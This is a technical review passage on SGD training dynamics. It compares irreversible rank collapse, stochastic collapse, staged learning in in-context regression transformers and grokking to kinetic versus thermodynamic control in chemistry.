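
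### The conditions and the experiment

The appendix of the proof gives explicit limits on the learning rate. For a three-layer network of width 100 with weight decay 0.1, known entries no larger than 1 and r = 1, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, whereas the experiments used learning rates of 0.2 to 0.4 to produce jumps. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover the experiments. However, its conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and the one-feature calculation suggests that absorbing regions exist at much higher rates.

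In the experiments, the networks were trained on three entries of a 2×2 matrix, with 1 in two opposite corners and a small number in a third. When the small number is 0.25, a rank-1 matrix must have 4 in the missing corner. Plain gradient descent usually finds a rank-2 matrix with a much smaller number there.

Wang and Jacot trained a three-layer network with strong weight decay and a high learning rate, and its matrix jumped down to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. They copied the network at various points in training and trained the copies with a weight decay of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.02. Only the copies made after the jump recovered the missing entry. In a harder version, with 0.1 in the third corner, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did.

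The jump does not lower the loss. The rank-1 matrix needs a sum of squared weights of at least 7.9, while a rank-2 matrix with 0.5 in the missing corner needs only 5.9. If weight decay is weak, both fit the known entries almost exactly, so the rank-2 solution has the lower loss. SGD still moved to rank 1, which is the solution the task requires.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether SGD can return to a higher rank, because the rank-1 matrix fits all three known entries and the data no longer push the network to add a second feature. A stronger test would use data that a rank-1 solution cannot fit.

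### Networks that gained rank

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* provides such data and reports the opposite result. Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately trapped three-layer networks, which then moved from no features to one and from one to two.

| | Wang and Jacot | Ersoy and Wiesner |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Three matrix entries, which rank 1 can fit | 512 examples with two features |
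| Batch size | 1 | 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.2 to 0.4 when jumps occurred | 0.08 in the trap runs |
| Weight decay | 0.1 when jumps occurred, then 0.001 | 0.32 in the text, 0.03 in a figure caption |
| Time | About 2,000 steps to the jump in the main run | About 44,000 steps to go from one feature to two |
| Change in rank | 2 to 1 | 0 to 1 to 2 |

The two results do not formally contradict each other, because the trap experiment uses a different task and a learning rate far above the theorem's limit. But Wang and Jacot expect the result that SGD cannot leave to extend to ordinary squared error, and the one-feature calculation applies to the trap experiment too. For the weaker feature, xy averages 0.8, and its average over a batch of 64 has a standard deviation of about 0.16 if the outputs have unit variance. With a weight decay of 0.32 and a remaining weight of 0.05, a batch would enlarge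 the weight only if its average xy exceeded 6.4. Weight decay would halve the weight about every 27 steps, or just over three passes through the data, so an escape after 5,500 passes should not happen. At a weight decay of 0.03, the weight would halve only every 36 passes, but it would still vanish long before pass 5,500.

One possible explanation is that the weight decay in the program was weaker than stated, or that the networks had another source of noise. Without weight decay, a remaining weight of about 0.0004 in each layer would grow on its own and restore the feature in about 44,000 steps, with no barrier to cross. However, that wait would be proportional to 1/η, and a straight line through the logarithms of such waits at the five learning rates tested gives an R² of only 0.91, compared with 0.991 for the measured waits. Slow growth alone therefore does not account for the measured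 waits.

The results therefore have different stated conditions, but their proposed mechanisms conflict for a network that has almost completely lost a feature. Recording the size of the lost feature's weights before any escape would help resolve this conflict. If the weights shrink exponentially and the network still escapes, something other than batch noise and the gradient must be acting on it. Ladewig and colleagues, from the same group as the trap experiment, call noise-driven escapes possible but rare, but their analysis has no noise and so does not test this.

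### Flat solutions that hold SGD

SGD can also get stuck without weight decay. In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (2024), Guillaume Corlouer ran SGD on loss landscapes with one or two parameters. Some minima were sharp, meaning that the loss rises quadratically around them, and others were degenerate, meaning flatter. Here too, the noise near a minimum disappears along flat directions.

The first landscape, (w + 1.8)²(w − 1.8)⁴, has a sharp minimum on the left and a flat one on the right. Of 10,000 runs with random starts, nearly all were in the flat minimum after 500 steps. The Bayesian posterior also favors the flat minimum as data accumulate. The escapes from the sharp minimum were probably not typical barrier crossings, because the learning rate times the curvature there was at least 1.7, close to the value of 2 beyond which each step overshoots more than the last. Corlouer likewise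 found that the sharpness of the minimum affected escape more than the height of the barrier.

When the loss rose as the fourth power of distance from one minimum and the sixth power from the other, no run that started near the fourth-power minimum left it. The posterior favors the sixth-power minimum, which is flatter, but only weakly. The learning coefficients are 1/4 and 1/6, so the odds in its favor grow as n^(1/12), where n is the amount of data, and doubling them takes about 4,000 times as much data.

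A third landscape had no barrier. Its loss, (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴, is zero along the line w₁ = 0 and flattest at the origin. A thousand runs reached this line or started on it, and after 5,000 steps they remained spread along it. With w₁² in place of w₁⁴, noise could push runs off the line, and the gradient then moved them slowly towards the origin. The posterior concentrates at the origin in both cases. With w₁⁴, however, the learning coefficient is 1/4 both at the origin and along the line, so the posterior's preference for the origin grows only with the logarithm of n. The experiments show that SGD can stop where Bayesian learning would continue, but they exaggerate how strongly a Bayesian learner with limited data would favour the origin.

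### Collapse towards simpler networks

Noise can also draw a network towards a region where the noise vanishes. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) calls a set of parameters invariant if SGD can never leave it once it is exactly inside. If all the weights into and out of a hidden unit are zero, they usually stay zero. If two units in a layer have identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. A plain network with four hidden layers of 100 units has 400 invariant sets of the first kind and 19,800 of the second.

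To see how noise pulls a network towards such a set, suppose each batch multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so after 100 steps the average weight is about 130 times its starting value. But a step of each kind together multiplies the weight by 0.9, so the typical weight after 100 steps is about 1/200 of its starting value. A few runs with very large weights raise the average, while most runs approach zero.

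The same effect can hold a network at a local maximum of the loss. Suppose the gradient pushes a weight away from zero at a rate of μ times the weight, and the noise has strength ζ times the weight. The weight typically shrinks toward zero if ζ²/2 exceeds μ. Since ζ² is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, raising the learning rate can make SGD approach a point it would otherwise leave.

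Chen, Kunin and colleagues looked for this in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, trained for up to a million steps. Many units in the same layer developed nearly identical weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units, but changing the batch size had no simple effect. In another experiment, they lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at different times after the training loss had levelled off. Networks that had spent longer at the higher rate had fewer independent units and higher test accuracy.

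This kind of collapse is not always permanent. In the two-layer linear model, a feature of strength s typically shrinks when the learning rate is above 2s/ζ² and grows when it is below. With s = 0.05 and ζ = 1, a learning rate of 0.2 shrinks the feature by a factor of about 22,000 over 100 units of time. After the rate drops to 0.02, the feature takes 125 units of time to recover. The network's state therefore depends on how long it previously trained at the higher rate, much as in hysteresis. In the three-layer network with weight decay, lowering the learning rate would not restore the feature.

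The theory of stochastic collapse treats training as continuous, but Wang and Jacot argue that continuous approximations cannot reproduce absorbing sets. Their criticism applies to Langevin dynamics with constant noise. A continuous model whose noise changes with the parameters as it does in SGD has the same invariant sets as SGD, as *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) notes. However, the continuous model's noise is unbounded, so a network near an invariant set usually has some small chance of leaving, whereas the noise from a single batch is bounded. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) finds that SGD with finite batches can stay near an invariant set that noiseless gradient descent would leave.

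### Outcomes that are neither kinetic nor thermodynamic

One-way steps can lead to a final state that forms slowly and is not the most stable. Suppose that a system starts in S and turns into F at a rate of 10 or into G at a rate of 1. F turns into G at a rate of 0.1, and G turns back into F at 0.01. F also turns into H at a rate of 0.001, and H never turns back. After one unit of time, about 83 percent of the system is in F, as under kinetic control. After 100 units, G outnumbers F by about ten to one, as under thermodynamic control. But F keeps turning into H, however stable H is, and H contains half of the system after about 7,600 units and 99 percent after about 50,000.

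The counterpart in Wang and Jacot's setting would be a matrix whose known entries need at least rank 5 to fit. Gradient training might first fit the entries with a matrix of higher rank. A Bayesian learner with enough data would favor rank 5 over rank 1, because a rank-1 matrix is simpler but cannot fit the entries. In the limit that the theorem describes, SGD would end at rank 1 or below, which is neither the solution that forms fastest nor the one the Bayesian learner favors.

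A reaction that gives off a gas is similarly one-way in an open flask, because the escaped gas cannot react back. Closing the flask would allow the reverse reaction, but a training run would need a different kind of noise or a change in weight decay to go back. The transition to lower rank may also take far longer than any real training run, in which case the network stops at a solution of higher rank.

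Measuring probability currents would not reveal this kind of control. Once every run is in H, no runs move between H and the other states, so the flows in both directions are zero and detailed balance holds. But lower free energy is not why the runs are in H. To detect the one-way step, an experimenter would have to start some runs in H and see whether any leave.

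## Three explanations of learning in stages

A network that makes an irreversible transition stays at the solution it reaches. Many networks instead stay at one solution for thousands of training steps and then move to another that fits the training data better. Three different processes can produce this pattern, with similar loss curves.

In successive equilibria, each stage is the preferred solution under the current conditions, and the network moves to the next stage because those conditions change. For example, a pond freezes as the air cools, and a Bayesian learner switches from a simple solution to a complex one as data accumulate.

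In Ostwald-like learning, the conditions stay fixed and the early stage is never the most stable one. It comes first because it forms faster, as vaterite forms before calcite, and it lasts because a barrier separates it from the better solution.

A network slows near a saddle only because the slope there is slight. No barrier holds it in place, because some direction always leads down from a saddle. A saddle is therefore unstable and cannot be metastable.

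### How to tell them apart

| Test | Successive equilibria | Ostwald-like order | Slow passage near a saddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train longer under the same conditions | No further change | The network moves on, after waits that vary widely between runs | The network moves on, after fairly similar waits |
| Restart from the later solution | The network returns if the experimenter restores the earlier conditions | The network stays | The network stays |
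| Increase the noise | The simpler solution lasts longer | The wait shortens steeply | The wait shortens slightly |

The three explanations differ most in the last row. Suppose a network's distance from a saddle grows by 1 percent per step. It then takes about 690 steps to grow from 0.001 to 1. If batch noise sets the starting distance, halving the noise variance adds only about 35 steps. For a network behind a barrier ten times as high as the temperature, the same change halves the temperature and multiplies the average wait by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Under successive equilibria, doubling the temperature acts like halving the amount of data, so the network should keep the simpler solution until it has seen about twice as many examples.

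These predictions assume that noise acts at every solution, which SGD does not guarantee. The processes can also combine. For example, more data may favor a new solution long before the network crosses the barrier to it, a delay called hysteresis. When every step uses fresh examples, longer training also means more data, so the first test needs a fixed dataset.

### A network that could generalise or memorise

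Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a case where the formulas for both solutions are known. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on in-context regression. Each input sequence contains 16 examples of one task, which is a hidden list t of eight weights. Each example is a list x of eight random numbers and an answer y = t·x plus noise. The network predicts each answer from the examples before it.

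Each run drew its tasks from a fixed set, whose size ranged from 1 to 32,768. One further run drew a new task for every sequence. There are two good strategies. Ridge regression estimates the task from the examples alone:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

Here X and Y hold the examples seen so far, σ² is the variance of the noise (0.125) and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression assumes only that tasks follow a bell curve, so it also works on tasks that were not in the training set. The memorising strategy averages the training tasks, weighting each in proportion to exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the examples)/(2σ²)). A task that is off by 1 on each of two examples gets e⁻⁸, or about 1/3,000, of the weight of a task that fits perfectly.

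For any finite set of tasks, memorising gives the lowest possible error on those tasks but does badly on new ones. Memorising and ridge regression differ most early in a sequence, because ridge needs about eight examples to determine eight weights, while a learner that knows the candidate tasks often needs only two or three.

### Results by number of tasks

Carroll and colleagues followed each network's error on new tasks, which is low for ridge and high for memorising.

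| Training tasks | Path of the network | Step with the lowest error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Straight to memorising | 40 or earlier |
| 6 and 8 | Partly towards ridge, then memorising | 1,360 and 1,860 |
| 16 to 128 | Towards ridge, then memorising | From 2,570 (16 tasks) to 14,700 (128 tasks) |
| 182 and 256 | Towards ridge, then partly away from it | 24,900 and 29,700 |
| 362 or more | To ridge, where it stayed | 28,300 or later |

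All runs lasted 150,000 steps. The networks with 182 and 256 tasks were still improving very slowly at the end, so they may not have settled at their final position between the strategies.

The error on new tasks could rise for other reasons, so Carroll and colleagues also compared the networks' predictions on one task that every training set contained. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which measurements vary most. The second strongest direction matched the difference between ridge and memorising, although the analysis had no information about either strategy. As the number of tasks grew towards the threshold, the networks' paths bent further towards ridge. However, the two strongest directions accounted for only 27.5 percent of the variation, and the method can produce curved paths from random drift. The bend is credible because it agrees with the error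 on new tasks.

### The case for successive equilibria

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour through ridge with the free energy formula that Chen and colleagues applied to polygons. With few tasks, memorising has both lower loss and lower complexity, so the posterior favors it from the start. With an intermediate number, memorising has lower loss but a higher learning coefficient λ, so the posterior favors ridge until enough data accumulate. With many tasks, memorising has a similar loss to ridge but is much more complex, so the posterior should favor ridge until the amount of data is very large.

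Unlike the polygon runs, these runs meet the basic requirement for successive equilibria. Each sequence appeared once, so the amount of data grew by 1,024 sequences at every step.

To test the explanation, Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for each trained network as 30 times the average rise in loss during a noisy search like Chen and colleagues'. Among networks that memorised, λ increased with the number of tasks. It passed the value for ridge at about the number of tasks where the detours began, as the explanation requires.

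The estimate stopped rising above 32 tasks, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that these networks memorised incompletely. The detours kept getting longer between 32 and 128 tasks, so the shrinking difference in loss would have to account for the delay in that range. No network memorised with 362 tasks or more, so nobody could measure the complexity of a memorising solution there, and the claim that it is much higher remains an expectation.

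Estimates of λ during training give mixed support. In some runs with a small or moderate number of tasks, λ jumped at about the step where the network turned away from ridge. In runs with more tasks, the jump was weaker or absent, and a general decline in λ late in training may have hidden it.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, apply the same trade-off to strategies instead of regions of parameter space. They model a network's answer as an average of a general and a memorising prediction, weighted by posterior probabilities that depend on each strategy's loss and complexity. With three fitted parameters, their formula almost perfectly predicted the outputs of transformers on three tasks, one of them regression, and it also worked for training settings left out of the fit. It implies that the time before a network turns to memorising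 grows faster than the number of training tasks. The formula describes the timing well, but this does not show that the networks were at equilibrium, since a solution learned quickly and then replaced by a better one learned more slowly could produce the same timing.

### Why some networks never leave ridge

Under the Bayesian explanation, the posterior must eventually switch to memorising for any finite number of tasks, because memorising has the lower loss. But in the experiments, the networks trained on 362 or more tasks stayed at ridge. Carroll and colleagues do not settle why, but they list several possible reasons, including too little training and too small a network.

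A rough calculation suggests that too little training is unlikely to be the reason. After four examples, ridge has no information about four of a task's eight dimensions, which adds 4 to its squared error on average. The added error falls to 3, 2 and 1 after five, six and seven examples. Over this range, an ideal memoriser with 362 candidates has usually already found the right task. Averaged over the 16 predictions in a sequence, its squared error is therefore at least about 0.5 lower than ridge's.

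The learning coefficient cannot exceed half the number of parameters, which here is about 1.3 million. If memorising had this maximum coefficient and ridge had a coefficient of zero, the posterior would switch to memorising once n/log n passed 2.65 million. That happens at about 47 million sequences, or step 46,000, and training continued for another 100,000 steps. Bayes' rule calls for the log-likelihood instead of the squared error, which would make the difference in loss larger and the switch earlier. The constants in the formula would have to be enormous to delay the switch until after training ended.

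The same arithmetic casts doubt on the explanation below the threshold. With 16 tasks, memorising has a loss more than 1 lower than ridge, and the network came closest to ridge after about 2.6 million sequences. The posterior could favor ridge until then only if λ were at least 178,000 higher for memorising. To produce an estimate that large, the noisy search would have to raise the loss by about 6,000. A network that always answers zero has a loss of only about 8, so the measured complexities are almost certainly far smaller. Ridge was therefore probably not the Bayes-favored phase when the networks were near it, which fits Ostwald-like order or slow descent better than successive equilibria.

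The Bayesian explanation could still hold if each training step counts as far fewer than 1,024 data points. If each step counted as one data point, a difference in λ of about 6,300 would be enough to keep ridge preferred to the end of training with 362 tasks. Carroll and colleagues suggest that steps may contribute unequally to the effective amount of data, and that networks may become less able to change late in training. But without a rule for converting steps into data points, the formula can fit almost any timing.

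The remaining possibility is that the network cannot memorise so many tasks accurately. Storing 362 tasks takes only 2,896 numbers, a tiny fraction of the network's parameter count, but the network must also compare the tasks with the examples. Smaller transformers had slightly lower thresholds, so limited capacity may be part of the explanation.

### Two thresholds in a related task

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for two limits, one set by speed and one by capacity. Their transformers predicted sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network could generalise by counting which states had followed the current state earlier in the sequence, or it could identify the chain and recall its transition probabilities. Recall needs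 fewer observations but works only for chains seen in training.

With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised without first generalising in this way. Above that number, they generalised first and memorised later. Gibson and colleagues showed that this lower threshold depends on which ability develops faster. Slowing learning in the part of the network that generalises roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which chain it was seeing sped up memorising and raised the threshold tenfold. Of 64 runs at 94 chains with different random seeds, some soon learned to generalise and others never did.

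The time spent generalising grew with the number of chains K as (7,000 − K)⁻², so a network with 6,000 chains would generalise about 12 times as long as one with 3,500. Gibson and colleagues infer that above about 7,000 chains the network would never memorise. A separate measurement of how many chains it memorises gave about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations, since no finite run can show that a network will never change. In a simplified model, the limit came mainly from the layers that turn a chain's identity into predictions, and removing one hidden layer lowered the limit by a factor of ten.

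Between the two thresholds, the network therefore learns to generalise faster than it learns to memorise, even though memorising gives lower loss. Above the upper threshold, generalising gives the lowest achievable loss, so the network needs no barrier to keep generalising. If the threshold in the regression experiments has the same cause, networks trained on 362 tasks are already at their lowest-loss solution and are not trapped.

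The chemist's two-flask test could settle this. An experimenter could train a network to imitate the ideal memoriser for 362 tasks, then switch it to ordinary training. If the network kept memorising, it would have enough capacity to do so, and ridge would be a trap or a very slow stretch of training. If it went back to ridge, memorising would not be stable under ordinary training.

### A race between two abilities

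In the Markov-chain experiments, the two abilities share some layers. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) analyses a simpler case in which the abilities are almost separate. Each sequence contains 100 labelled items, then repeats one of them without its label. The network can find the missing label by looking back at the earlier copy, which is in-context learning, or by memorising the labels of all K items in the training set.

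Both abilities develop in response to the errors the network still makes. As memorising removes errors, in-context learning has less to improve on and develops more slowly. If memorising finishes first, in-context learning never develops. This closely resembles two crystal forms growing from the same supply of dissolved material.

In their simplified model, the time needed to acquire in-context learning is about

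N√(2π)·e^(−β₀)

where N is the number of items in a sequence and β₀ is the initial strength with which the network matches identical items. For N = 100, the time is about 250 units if β₀ is 0, 150 if it is 0.5 and 410 if it is −0.5. Small differences between random starts can therefore decide the race. Near the threshold, at 9,666 items, about 250 runs either acquired in-context learning fairly early or did not acquire it at all.

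The time needed to memorise grew roughly as K^0.7. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold that rises as N^1.43, so doubling the sequence length should multiply the threshold by about 2.7. The measured exponent was 1.41. Nguyen and Reddy also found that their network had the capacity to memorise every dataset they tried up to 50,000 items, so in this case speed alone set the threshold.

Unlike the Bayesian explanation, the model attributes the loss of in-context learning to weight decay. Once a network can look labels up in the context, its errors are small and memorising continues very slowly. As memorising takes over the predictions, the data push less on the weight that supports lookup, and weight decay shrinks that weight to zero. In the experiments, in-context learning faded only if weight decay was stronger on the attention layer than on the rest of the network. Carroll and colleagues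 used no weight decay, so this mechanism cannot explain why their networks left ridge, though the race may still explain why ridge came first.

### Restarting from the later solution

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct restart experiments, reported in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained small transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two labelled images and a third to identify, which belonged to the same class as one of the first two. In-context learning appeared early, then gave way to a hybrid strategy in which the network had memorized each class's label but could produce it only if that label was in the sequence.

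Singh and colleagues tested whether the early strategy would return by training networks on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve, then switching them to the ordinary data at various points. Networks switched early went through a temporary stage of in-context learning, but those switched late never did, even though a new network trained on the ordinary data would have. This is consistent with both Ostwald-like order and slow passage near a saddle. It does not quite rule out successive equilibria, because a Bayesian learner would also have counted the earlier data, which favored the hybrid strategy. Ruling them out would require a fixed dataset small enough for the posterior to favor in-context learning.

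The experiments also show that one stage can help another form. In-context learning developed slowly on data that no other strategy could solve, but much faster when the researchers supplied the second layer of a network that had already learned the hybrid strategy. The two strategies share that layer and differ in the first, where attention switches from the previous item to the current one. In this case, the early stage forms quickly partly because it lies close to the path towards the later one.

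When Singh and colleagues made the labelled example identical to the image to be classified, in-context learning no longer faded. They reasoned that the change had made in-context learning as accurate as the hybrid strategy. In their mathematical model, if two strategies can reach equally low loss, the one that forms faster persists. In chemical terms, this is kinetic control between two equally stable products that do not interconvert in the time allowed.

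### Memorising as a slow refinement of generalising

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether ridge and memorising are separate solutions. They analysed the same kind of regression task with kernel regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input. Kernel regression has a single best fit for each amount of data, so it has no barriers or competing valleys.

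The kernel learns simple functions of the input before complicated ones. With little data, it predicts from the average training task. With more, it learns third-degree terms (products of three input numbers), which are enough to approximate ridge regression. Higher-degree terms then shift its predictions towards the particular training tasks. The general solution is in effect an unfinished version of the memorising one. With 16 examples of eight numbers each, the kernel needs roughly 8,000 sequences to learn the third-degree terms and far more to memorise.

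Kernel regression is a mild form of successive equilibria, since the best fit changes as data accumulate but no phase replaces another. The limit on λ in the calculation above does not apply to it, because a kernel has no fixed number of parameters. When Turnbull and Simon trained only the last layer of a comparable network with SGD, the error on new tasks also fell and then rose, although the loss landscape was a single bowl. A bowl that is steep in some directions and almost flat in others can therefore produce a long pause without a trap or a saddle.

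According to the theory, the higher-degree terms depend on how far the set of training tasks departs from a bell curve. A large random set departs from it less than a small one, so the network takes longer to start memorising. To separate the effect of a set's shape from that of its size, Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks, some adjusted to reduce or remove the fourth-order departure from a bell curve, known as kurtosis. Reducing kurtosis to 30 percent delayed memorising, and removing it kept the transformers generalising throughout training.

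This could also explain the regression threshold. Networks with 362 tasks may still be on their way to memorising, which could greatly lower their loss but depends on functions they learn very slowly. If so, longer runs would eventually show memorisation. The transformer experiment supports the role of kurtosis but does not rule out a barrier, because a less distinctive set of tasks could also make a barrier harder to cross.

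### From saddle to saddle

Zhang, Saxe and Latham give the most general account of slow passage. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2025), they define a simple solution as one that a network could compute with few units (hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads).

Their explanation starts from the fact that the loss landscape of a wide network contains the best solutions of all narrower networks. A wider network can copy a narrow network's best solution, for example by splitting one unit into two or by leaving the extra units at zero, and the gradient of the loss there is still zero. In the wider network this point is usually a saddle, because the spare units could lower the loss further. Invariant sets, on which the wide network behaves like a narrow one, connect these points.

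A network visits these saddles in order only if it starts using its units a few at a time. Zhang and colleagues identify two reasons why it might. The first applies to two-layer linear networks, where the data determine the order because each feature grows exponentially at a rate set by its strength. If two features have strengths of 1 and 0.5 and both start at 0.001, the weaker one is only about 0.03 when the stronger one reaches 1.

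In simplified attention layers, the random initialization determines the order in which units grow, because units that begin slightly larger grow disproportionately faster. In the simplest equation of this kind, a unit's growth rate equals the square of its size. If one unit starts at 0.002 and another at 0.001, the second has reached only about 0.002 when the first reaches 1.

The two mechanisms predict different effects of adding units and of making features equally strong, and simulations confirmed these predictions. Adding units shortens the plateaus of attention layers but hardly affects linear networks. The plateaus shorten because the largest starting values lie closer together when there are more units. If all features are equally strong, a linear network keeps only its first plateau, while an attention layer keeps its plateaus. Larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus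 in both.

The theory covers only gradient descent with tiny steps and no noise, and it derives the order of learning only for two-layer networks. Networks with tanh units, which flatten large signals, need not follow the pattern. SGD noise can also pull a network towards an invariant set and keep it nearby, as in stochastic collapse, so noise may lengthen a plateau instead of shortening it.

Transformers show at least one plateau of this type. In the Markov-chain experiments, the networks first predicted from how often each state occurred, and only later learned which states followed which. Gibson and colleagues reduced the network to a model with two main parameters and found that a nearly flat, saddle-like region caused the delay. Two weak statistical regularities in the data tilted this region towards the better solution, so the network didn't need a rare fluctuation to leave it. The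 delay grew with sequence length N roughly as N/log N. As the theory had predicted, removing one regularity made the corresponding parameter grow with the square of time instead of linearly.

It is unknown whether ridge is itself a saddle for a network trained on, say, 64 tasks. Measuring the curvature of the loss when the network is closest to ridge would show whether the loss curves downward in some direction. Repeating the run with many random seeds would also help, since Carroll and colleagues trained one network for each number of tasks, all from the same starting parameters.

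### Stages in which complexity falls

In earlier work that Carroll and colleagues summarise, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues trained a similar but smaller transformer on a new regression task for every sequence. It soon learned to answer close to zero for every input, the best answer possible without using the examples. It then began to use the examples, and its estimated λ rose sharply.

In the next two stages, λ fell. The network's predictions on ordinary tasks stayed about the same, but it became worse at extremely rare tasks with very large weights. Many internal weights shrank to zero, so the network concentrated its computation on fewer dimensions.

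Successive equilibria do not easily explain these last two stages. The later solution had about the same loss and a lower λ, so the posterior should have favored it from the start. If so, the network reached the more complex solution first only because it was easier to reach. Falling complexity also conflicts with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, although Carroll and colleagues note that lower-order terms in the formula could allow such steps.

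The estimates of λ need some caution, because the theory defines λ at a minimum of the loss and a network may not be at one in the middle of training. The shrinking weights are independent evidence that the network became simpler, but they do not distinguish Ostwald-like order from a slow slide along a nearly flat valley. A search for a barrier would have to start from the more complex solution and vary the learning rate and batch size separately.

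All of the larger regression networks showed a similar decline in λ, at about the time networks near the threshold would have had to leave ridge. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the loss of active weights made further change difficult. Resetting some of those weights to small random values in a network trained on 362 tasks would test this idea. If the network then began to memorise, the loss of those weights had been keeping it at ridge.

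## Grokking as late arrival at a preferred solution

In the regression experiments, some networks first found a general solution and later switched to memorising their training tasks. Grokking reverses this order. A network fits its training examples early, does no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly generalises. Alethea Power and colleagues first described this in 2022, in small networks that learned arithmetic.

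A typical task is addition modulo a prime number p, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. With p = 67 there are 4,489 pairs of numbers. The network trains on some of them and must predict the sums of the rest. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) opens with an example in which the network memorises the training pairs within a few hundred steps. Its accuracy on the other pairs stays at chance for tens of thousands of steps, then jumps to 100 percent.

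Grokking looks like a chemical reaction in which a product that forms quickly slowly turns into a more stable one, as the 1,2 bromide turns into the 1,4 bromide. For the comparison to hold, the memorising solution must be less stable than the generalising one, and a barrier must keep the network in the memorising solution. The evidence for lower stability is much better than the evidence for a barrier.

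### The more complex solution comes first

In Chen and colleagues' polygon network, every step lowered the loss and raised the learning coefficient λ. Grokking differs because the memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly, and the more complex memorising solution appears first. When losses are equal, the solution with lower λ has the higher posterior probability at every sample size, so a Bayesian learner would prefer the generalising solution from the start. Successive equilibria cannot explain the delay either, because the dataset stays fixed. This order agrees with Ostwald's rule but not with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which predicts that SGD does not move to a simpler solution that fits at least as well.

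*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* provides measurements from 100 two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained on addition modulo 53. After the networks memorised their training examples, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. The estimate uses only training data, so it is not just another measure of test accuracy.

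The paper's formulas give weaker support to the claim that the memorising solution is more complex. For this network they give a λ of at most 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for a typical generalising one, but the claim requires the memorising solution to have the higher λ. The memorising formula holds the hidden layer fixed and counts only the output weights, whereas the generalising formula counts both layers. The paper allows for a generalising network that uses fewer distinct hidden units, but it would need to use fewer than about 344 of the 1,024 to have the lower λ. The claim therefore rests on the measured fall in λ.

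### What could cause the delay

Researchers have proposed several explanations. They differ in what they predict when an experimenter changes the noise or the learning rate.

| Cause of the delay | If there is no noise | If the learning rate halves | Waits with different random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A barrier in the loss | The network never generalises | The delay grows steeply | Some are very short and some very long |
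| A random search through a flat region | The network never generalises | The delay grows about fourfold | They vary widely |
| A slow drift driven by weight decay | The network still generalises | The delay doubles | They are fairly similar |

The fourfold figure assumes that the length of each random step is proportional to the learning rate. A random walk with steps half as long needs four times as many steps to cover the same distance.

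### A first-order transition at equilibrium

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, compared grokking to the condensation of water vapour. They trained their networks to equilibrium with Langevin dynamics, so the results describe a Bayesian posterior rather than a delay in training.

In one task, the correct answer depended on a single direction in the input. With little data, the weights of every hidden unit fluctuated around zero overlap with that direction. Beyond a threshold, some units aligned with it while others stayed near zero, like droplets forming in vapour. With still more data, all of them aligned. The threshold depends on

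u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴·d·N)

where n is the number of examples, σ² the variance of the noise, d the number of inputs, N the number of hidden units, and σ_a² sets the size of the output weights. In one version of the task, the transition came at u ≈ 30.2. Doubling the data multiplies u by four, and doubling the width halves it.

Standard grokking happens over time with a fixed amount of data, so this theory identifies the preferred solution but doesn't predict how long a network takes to reach it. The theory does allow for a barrier between the two states of a hidden unit. These states are separate minima, and the differences in log-probability between them and the intermediate states grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d. The time for a unit to cross would then grow exponentially with d. The theory's main approximation also removes the gap between training and test performance, although Rubin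 and colleagues observed that gap in experiments on finite datasets.

### Measuring the volume of solutions

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) looked for a barrier directly in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* by measuring how much of a one-layer transformer's parameter space belongs to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. The logarithm of that volume is an entropy. An ordinary sampler would spend nearly all its time in the largest regions, so they used the Wang–Landau method, which keeps a running estimate of the entropy and pushes the network away from combinations it has already visited. Mapping the entropy for addition modulo 67 took 60 million updates, at about 100 GPU-hours per million.

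At low training loss, they found no dip in volume between memorising and generalising networks, and the generalising networks occupied more volume. Training loss also did not rise on the way from memorising to generalising. The test accuracy of the most common kind of network changed continuously as the loss fell, whereas a first-order transition would make it jump. They concluded that there is no free-energy barrier and that the memorising state is not even metastable.

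They compared the delay to the ageing of glass. A liquid that cools too fast to crystallise becomes a disordered solid, which then changes very slowly towards a more stable arrangement. Similarly, the optimiser lowers the loss so fast that the network ends up in a rare kind of low-loss solution, where the gradients are too small to move it quickly. When they kept the length of the weight vector at 30, grokking largely disappeared and the network stayed close to the most common kind of solution throughout training.

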